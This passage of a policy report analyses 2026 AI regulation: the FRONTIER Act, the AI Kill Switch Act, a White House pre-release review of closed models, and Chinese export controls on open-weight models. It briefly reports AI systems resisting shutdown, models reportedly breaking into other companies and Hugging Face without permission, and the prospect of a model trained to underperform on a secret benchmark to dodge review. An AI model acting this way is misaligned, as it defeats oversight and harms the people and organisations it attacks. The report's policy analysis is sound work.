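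A very large developer has 14 days to tell the licensed body what it will do about any corrections the body recommends. The body then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, and the developer must send this opinion to the government. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the corrections, although later regulations might. A poor assessment would embarrass a company, but it wouldn't automatically stop a release.

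The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The administration would therefore have had to follow this process if it had cited such a risk to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

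For most of the rules, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million. That might bankrupt Pell, the company in the SB 53 example, which has $40 million in revenue and which California could not fine at all. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

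### A laboratory that spends billions and earns almost nothing

Suppose a laboratory called Tarn has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. Over 36 months it has spent $12 billion of investors' money on AI and earned $30 million in revenue. Its spending is high enough for the top tier, but it is in the lowest tier because its revenue is below $50 million.

The table shows how the tier changes with the figures.

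| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Largest training run | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | $30 million | $12 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| Tarn with a few more customers | $60 million | $12 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Large |
| Tarn with a popular product | $5.1 billion | $12 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Very large |
| A rival that spends much more | $4.9 billion | $40 billion | 10^27 | Large |
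| A bank | $150 billion | $12 billion | 10^24 | None |
| The biotechnology start-up | $10 million | $30 million | 10^24 | None |

If Tarn keeps its model for its own research, it has even fewer duties. A developer must issue the public report only when it makes a model available to others, and only developers in the upper tiers must provide summaries of internal risks. Tarn would have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but the government might know little about the model until something went wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover Tarn fully because the company spends about $4 billion a year.

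The bill would be better without the revenue tests, which do little to justify this gap. The spending tests already exclude start-ups that can't afford audits, so the revenue tests mainly exempt rich laboratories with few sales.

The definition of an affiliate could create another gap. Read literally, it covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary" but omits direct control. A technology company that owned Tarn outright might argue that its revenue didn't count. This is almost certainly unintended, and adding a few words would fix it.

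The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them, but only Congress could lower them. If a developer in 2028 matched today's best models with 2 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not bring the developer into the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was.

### Published weights and models derived from others

The bill neither exempts open models nor bans them. A developer must explain in its framework how it protects weights that are not public, but it remains free to publish them. If it releases the weights of a model it has been hosting, and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the release counts as a substantial modification and the developer must publish a new report.

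If Muse Spark took more than 10^26 operations to train, for example, Meta would probably have had to file one report when it introduced the closed model in April 2026 and another when it published the weights in October. This rule is sensible because Meta could reverse the first decision but not the second. The bill doesn't specify whether the assessment must cover a version without safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did, though the Under Secretary could add that to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

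The definition of critical safety incidents fits open models badly because it includes the "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights. If someone removes a model's safeguards in breach of its licence, an open developer that hears about it might have to file a report within 72 hours. People alter popular open models all the time, so the government could receive many reports of little value.

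Emergency orders also apply to models derived from a model the government has suspended. They cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would include distilled models. An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not recall open weights held by anyone else.

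Suppose the Secretary suspends an open model that 100,000 people have already downloaded. The developer must stop distributing it, and a cloud company that hosts it under an agreement with the developer may have to stop too. Someone running a downloaded copy at home has no such duty, and neither does a Chinese company that distils the model independently. The rule on derived models would therefore mostly stop a developer from reissuing a suspended model under another name.

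Many open developers near the frontier might be outside the bill altogether. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with too little computing power for the model to make it a frontier developer under either the bill or SB 53, so an emergency order could not apply to the company on the basis of that model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and hosted models

On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers a company that

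- runs an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices,
- offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

Such a company would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the system from answering and shut it down. It would have 15 days to report incidents such as a system resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure. Ignoring the order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

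A developer that only publishes weights is not covered, because it doesn't host anything. A cloud company that earns $600 million from hosting that developer's model is covered and must be able to switch off its own service. But 600 start-ups that each earn $1 million from hosting it are not covered, even though together they have as many customers.

This puts the duty on whoever can carry it out, which solves the problem open developers had with early versions of SB 1047. It also does not cover downloaded copies, although Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and have to consider how developers make weights available.

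The bill's focus on hosted systems suits the incidents its sponsors had in mind. Lieu argues in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill is urgent because advanced closed models are already hacking other companies without permission.

The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's orders the only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order was really based on such a risk and was therefore unenforceable.

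### What states could no longer require

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. This shows that the sponsors mean to displace duties already in force, though a state might argue that the word "new" protects them.

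States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

Some companies would have more duties under the federal tiers than under the state ones. Suppose a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, has $300 million in annual revenue, and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. California would require only the basic duties, because its revenue is below $500 million. The federal bill would also require a safety framework and a yearly audit.

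Harrow, the larger company in the SB 53 example, could have fewer duties under the FRONTIER Act. It earned $600 million last year, so California requires it to publish a framework. If it had spent only $800 million on AI over three years, it would be in the lowest federal tier, which requires no framework, and California could no longer require one.

The bill also protects more developers from state law than it regulates. Its own duties begin at 10^26 operations, but states could not impose duties in these areas on anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state could not require the biotechnology start-up to disclose a pathogen test, even though federal law wouldn't require it either.

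This gap would change little at first, because state frontier laws already exclude nearly all of these companies. But if California later wanted to cover smaller companies, as its legislature has said it might, it would have to wait for Congress. A better rule would override state duties only for developers that have equivalent federal duties.

### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a revolt against it that included House Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes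 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law, which may satisfy some of these critics, but its restrictions have no expiry date. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the Democrats, Scott Peters, said he had backed the June draft so he could improve it, and praised the new bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards.

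OpenAI gave the bill only partial support in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the bill's independent audits. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work.

Six days earlier, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had called for mandatory rules for a handful of well-resourced laboratories, with start-ups and researchers far from the frontier exempt. Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He also wanted the rules to be based on capability, which the FRONTIER Act measures only through compute.

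OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier, so it was supporting a burden that its smaller rivals would not share. That counts against the charge that closed frontier developers want rules mainly to burden small competitors. But OpenAI would also gain from the bill, which would prevent Massachusetts from requiring the 120-day reviews that the company opposes. Lehane says OpenAI prefers federal technical assessments to state ones, and that a recent jump in AI capabilities led it to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. His explanation may well be sincere, but these positions also serve the company's interests.

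Neither bill appears to have reached a vote in the full House. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee session that month to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

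Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the November midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but that differences between state laws will remain.

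## The White House review of August 2026: closed models only

While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, the Trump administration was using its existing powers to intervene in the release of frontier models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and by August the White House had completed a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. The scheme covered only closed developers and left out open models even at the frontier, whereas the EU exempts open models from some duties only if they are below its top tier.

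### The order that took Fable 5 offline

According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In it, Lutnick told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

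Americans could in principle have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company can block most users abroad by their internet addresses, but a US address doesn't reveal the user's citizenship. Customers regained access on 1 July, after Anthropic and the government had worked on the models' security.

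The government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor and common to other companies' models. LBC reported that Anthropic also said applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets Commerce send a company a private letter saying that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product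 that had needed no licence before.

### The same order applied to downloaded weights

The order worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Commerce had sent Meta the same letter in November 2026, a month after Meta published the weights of Muse Spark, Meta could have shut down its hosted service but could not have stopped anyone who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

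Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the developer, before it uploads the weights.

The Biden administration had also exempted published weights when it introduced export controls on the weights of some closed models in January 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

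### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Formally, the order does not rule out this kind of restriction, though it seemed to. The disclaimer limits only that section, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have by law, which would include Commerce's export controls.

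The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process, with three main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
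3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities can strengthen their defences early.

Tom's Hardware reports that a draft from May had allowed 90 days. The 30 days cover only the period before the partners get the model, so a public release could come considerably later.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although California and EU law would both treat it as a serious risk. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the order leaves the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

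Accounts differ on how voluntary the process is in practice. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. But according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards.

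Their caution is understandable after what happened to Anthropic. A closed developer that refuses a review knows Commerce can take its model off the market. Open developers have much less to fear once their weights are public, so this informal pressure on them would have been weaker even without an exemption.

### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies on 4 August, but the White House did not publish it. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

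Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account of the framework, which covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Employees' access would also be limited. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which most proposals overlook. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and encouraged companies to submit models as close to final as possible.

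Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta, whose Muse Spark was still closed. The reviews were therefore likely to cover three of the closed frontier developers. An open developer with an equally capable model would have been exempt.

The exemption applies to individual models rather than developers, so OpenAI could publish a successor to gpt-oss without a review, while its next closed model might need one. The leaked definition leaves unclear whether a model is exempt if its developer hosts it for six months before publishing the weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Such a model would still be closed when the government reviewed it, even though its weights would later be open.

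### Two equally capable models

Suppose two American companies, Larch and Sorrel, each finish a model on 1 September. The models have the same hacking ability, just above the NSA's threshold. Larch plans to sell access to its model, while Sorrel plans to publish its model's weights. Larch cooperates fully with the review, which takes all 30 days. Larch's partners then get the model two weeks before the public does.

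| Date | Larch's closed model | Sorrel's open model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Larch gives the government access | Sorrel publishes the weights |
| September | Officials test the model under tight security | Anyone can download, run and retrain it |
| 1 October | Trusted partners start using it to find flaws in their software | Defenders and attackers have both had it for a month |
| 15 October | The public gets access | No change |
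| 1 November, after someone finds a way past the safeguards | Larch can correct the filters, or Commerce can order it to cut off access | Sorrel can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work |

The partners' head start may matter more than the test. Suppose either model can find 400 serious flaws in widely used software, and the partners can fix 20 a day. In the two weeks before Larch's public release, they fix 280, leaving 120 for attackers to exploit. Sorrel's release gives defenders no head start, so all 400 flaws are open to attack on the first day.

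This protection delays Larch's revenue. Larch releases its model 44 days after Sorrel, and if it would have earned $8 million a day, it receives about $350 million later than planned or loses some of it to competitors. A month is also a long time in this market. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out in November, so a 30-day delay equals nearly half of that lead.

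The delay is still unlikely to persuade Larch to publish its weights. Thirty days is about 8% of the model's selling time if it sells for a year before it is outdated, and about 16% if it sells for six months. In the formal model of openness rules described earlier, the penalty for staying closed had to reach about 70% of revenue before a strong developer would open its model. The exemption therefore rewards developers that would have published anyway.

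### The case for leaving open models out

The White House has not explained the exemption publicly, so the reasons for it come from lobbyists, analysts and unnamed officials or executives.

One explanation for leaving out open models is that the review depends on cooperation, which Washington cannot expect from Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The government would have to deal with those models in other ways, such as restricting who may host them. This explains why the framework doesn't cover Moonshot, but not why it exempts Nvidia and other American open developers, which could submit their models as easily as OpenAI can.

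Support for American open models better explains the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more of them after the alarm about Chinese ones. The open-weights letter had appeared less than two weeks before the meeting, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in Washington the week before to see Trump and Lutnick. Nvidia staff also took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. None of this proves that Nvidia obtained the exemption, but the company had the opportunity and a clear interest.

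The policy case for leaving out open models is that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on them because they can't afford to train their own. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push these users towards Chinese models. That is a strong argument against a ban but a much weaker one against a month of testing, because few universities would switch to Qwen over a 30-day wait.

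A third possible reason is that open models are not yet dangerous enough to need a review. POLITICO's report, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), notes that they did not yet match the best American models. But the threshold already excludes models below it, so the exemption affects only open models that are good enough at hacking to be covered, and those are the open models that most need testing.

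### A release that nobody can undo

The main objection is that the government tests only closed models, even though open models are the ones whose release it couldn't reverse. This objection is especially strong because the review measures only hacking ability, and the case for special duties on open developers is stronger for hacking than for biology.

An August article in Tech Policy Press accepts much of the open developers' case. It calls a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but argues that open models should have to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. It also argues that the industry's July campaign, which was aimed at restrictions on Chinese models, "overshot its mark".

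Some critics also think the exemption helps China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models are largely Chinese, and that the administration seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said the framework could boost Chinese open-source companies. Delaying closed American models might well help those companies, but the exemption itself probably doesn't, because Chinese developers would skip the review whether or not Nvidia had to take part. Ending the exemption would help them more, since the only open models reviewed would be American.

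Not all open developers welcome being left out. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". A bank choosing between Larch and Sorrel might pay more for Larch's model because the NSA has tested it. Companies that work with open weights told her they weren't sure whether they could submit a model. Letting open developers volunteer their models for testing would answer this complaint and require little from the government beyond its testers' time.

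### Rules that only some developers have read

Smaller developers also objected to the secrecy. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without seeing it. The article also cites a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

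Accounts differ on who attended the meetings. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies", while Nolan's source recalled only a handful of companies. Since Nvidia was there, invitations seem to have depended more on a company's size than on its openness.

Secrecy can cause problems even for developers that are exempt or far below the threshold. A closed start-up whose next model might qualify has to plan its release without knowing what "state of the art" means, and an open developer can't tell how long its exemption will last. A large company that has read the rules can schedule its training and product launches around them.

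According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the test could train its model to do badly on it and avoid a review, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the definitions and procedures. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, similarly said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the text under freedom-of-information law.

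Critics disagreed about what should replace the secret process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, as her FRONTIER Act would provide.

### Whether the White House later added open models

The exemption was in doubt from the start. Mitchell's sources said officials had told companies on 4 August that the government was considering adding open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the next day in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might need a review later if there was a breakthrough in their capabilities. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to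 include open models once they reached the frontier.

This change would remove most of the difference between Larch and Sorrel before release, but officials would need to test Sorrel's model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the review remained voluntary, Sorrel could still publish the weights after a bad result unless Commerce stopped it.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No decision on open models appears to have become public by early December, although the White House could have changed the unpublished framework without announcing it. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight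 AI models* (2026).

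## China: open-weight developers under export controls

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the White House's review of closed American models does not cover them. In 2026, American officials discussed keeping Chinese models out of the United States, and Chinese officials discussed preventing the strongest ones from leaving China. Trivium China, a research firm, describes the two governments as restricting the same supply of models from opposite ends.

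### Why Chinese developers publish weights, and how they charge for them

Once a few Chinese developers had published good models, others came under pressure to do the same. Sacra's investor note *Moonshot Open-Sources Kimi K2 Weights* describes Moonshot's release of Kimi K2 in July 2025 as partly defensive. DeepSeek and others had already changed what customers expected to pay, and Chinese companies wanted models they could run on their own machines, so a developer that sold only hosted access had little to offer them. In November 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, found that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

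Open weights also help Chinese developers abroad. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a server in China may still run a downloaded Chinese model. The Chinese government has encouraged open releases. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing.

The drawback of free models is that a foreign hosting company can earn money from one and pay its developer nothing. *免费的代价*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, argues that Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have started using their licences to charge for their models abroad.

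Moonshot's licences became much stricter within a year, as Willison (2026) shows in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The K2 licence only required companies to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the K3 licence, a hosting company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in twelve months, which is a twelfth of the K2 revenue limit. Because all revenue counts, a company as large as Amazon would need an agreement before its first sale of K3. Meta put a very similar clause in its licence for Muse Spark Open three months later.

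Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used both permissive and conditional licences in August 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, after testing it anonymously as Ox Alpha. Goodtech's *Mystère Ox Alpha résolu* (2026) adds that the model has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. But Z.ai attached conditions to the licence of its flagship model. This makes commercial sense because the small model attracts developers, while large customers will pay for the flagship.

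The difference could also matter in the EU, where a plain MIT licence meets the conditions for an open model but a clause like Moonshot's would disqualify a model below the top tier from the exemption.

### Kimi K3's results

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at writing code for websites. In a broader ranking of text models, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

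Many American officials believed China was six to twelve months behind the United States. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. This is some evidence against the idea that developers publish only the models they cannot sell. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's price, so publishing the weights had not yet started a price war.

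K3 was much weaker at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws from the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

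K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated network with no active defenders. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same work. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the gap between what a criminal could get from K3 and from a closed American model was probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

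### Was K3 distilled from Fable 5?

On 22 July, five days before the weights came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of American models, including Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, who has an interest in looser chip controls, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

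Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes other critics who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

The joke leaves out that customers could use Fable 5 for a few days in June, before the Commerce Department's order took it offline until 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected some answers about five weeks before K3's launch and more in the last two weeks. It could have added them in the final stage of training, so it would not have needed to train the whole model in that time. The dates make it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but they don't rule out a late improvement from Fable's answers or earlier distillation from older American models.

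The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the hacking results support the accusation. Distillation could produce these results, since a closed model that refuses most hacking requests gives a copier few hacking answers to learn from. But K3 would also be weak at hacking if Moonshot had put less work into that skill. Anthropic's records of which accounts sent Fable large numbers of questions, and what they asked, would be much better evidence than the dates or the test scores.

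Even if Moonshot did it, "theft" may be the wrong word. Shen's experts point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The clearer complaint is breach of contract, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

On 8 September three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In November an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could widen the gap again by catching the accounts involved, but if distillation is only one of several factors, Chinese developers would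 remain close behind even with perfect enforcement.

Action against distillation mostly protects closed developers. A company that wants to distill an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, where the model's developer can't see the questions.

### The three tiers discussed in July

While American officials were accusing Moonshot of taking technology, Chinese officials were considering restrictions on sharing their country's own technology abroad. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The talks also covered unreleased models.

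The scheme reportedly under discussion would have sorted open models by strength. Developers of weaker models would only have needed to file them with the government. Stronger models would have needed a security review before release, and the government might have banned developers from publishing the strongest ones.

If this scheme had been in force that summer, and officials had put GLM-5.3-Flash in the bottom tier and Kimi K3 in the top one, Z.ai would have submitted a form. Moonshot would have had to keep K3's weights private, which would have made it a closed frontier developer and lost it the customers who want to run a model themselves. Alibaba could have borne a ban on releasing weights more easily, because it can sell hosted access through its own cloud.

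The tiers resemble the green, yellow and red zones that Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed in November for developers to apply voluntarily. The main difference is that a developer following the voluntary framework holds back a model because of what an attacker could do with it, while a government that controls exports may also hold back a harmless model because it is commercially valuable.

### What the October draft restricts

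On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules that were milder towards open developers. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies could not export 14 of the technologies and could export the other 26 only under restrictions. The banned technologies would include models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

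For other large models, the restrictions apply if a model meets any one of three conditions, which Rong (2026) sets out in the magazine 南风窗:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first condition uses the same number as California's SB 53. The third can cover a model that reached the frontier with little computing power, which SB 53 would not. But a model's rank depends on what other companies release. If a model with 1 trillion parameters ranks eighth in March and three better ones come out by June, it drops to eleventh and leaves the category, though it is no less capable. A model with 2.1 trillion parameters stays in the category even after it becomes outdated.

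The draft would control technology transfers. According to Rong, these include selling technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign company, letting a foreign buyer take control of the developer, and installing an unpublished restricted model on computers abroad. Customers abroad can still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

Rong traces the concern with takeovers to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off.

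The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The table shows how this would affect four models, according to Rong. ERNIE is a closed model from the search company Baidu.

| Model | Condition it meets | Published weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
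| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Among the top ten | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted, except for hosted access |

The closed model therefore gets the strictest treatment, which is the reverse of what the July scheme would have done. The exemption exists partly because China cannot recall published weights.

Strong models that have not yet been published are a harder case. Their weights are not public technology until release, so uploading them to an American website could count as an export. AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. That could mean a form that officials approve within a day, or it could amount to the security review discussed in July. Whether Moonshot publishes its next flagship may depend more on how this licensing works than on anything else in the draft.

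Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although it is unclear whether the company had to register the release. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery technologies. In *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, CSET interprets that addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. China does not lead in AI, but the draft suggests that officials now think its AI developers have much worth protecting.

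China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who said that an export control is usually not a ban. It also quotes Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist, who warned that the United States might soon retaliate with its own restrictions.

### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

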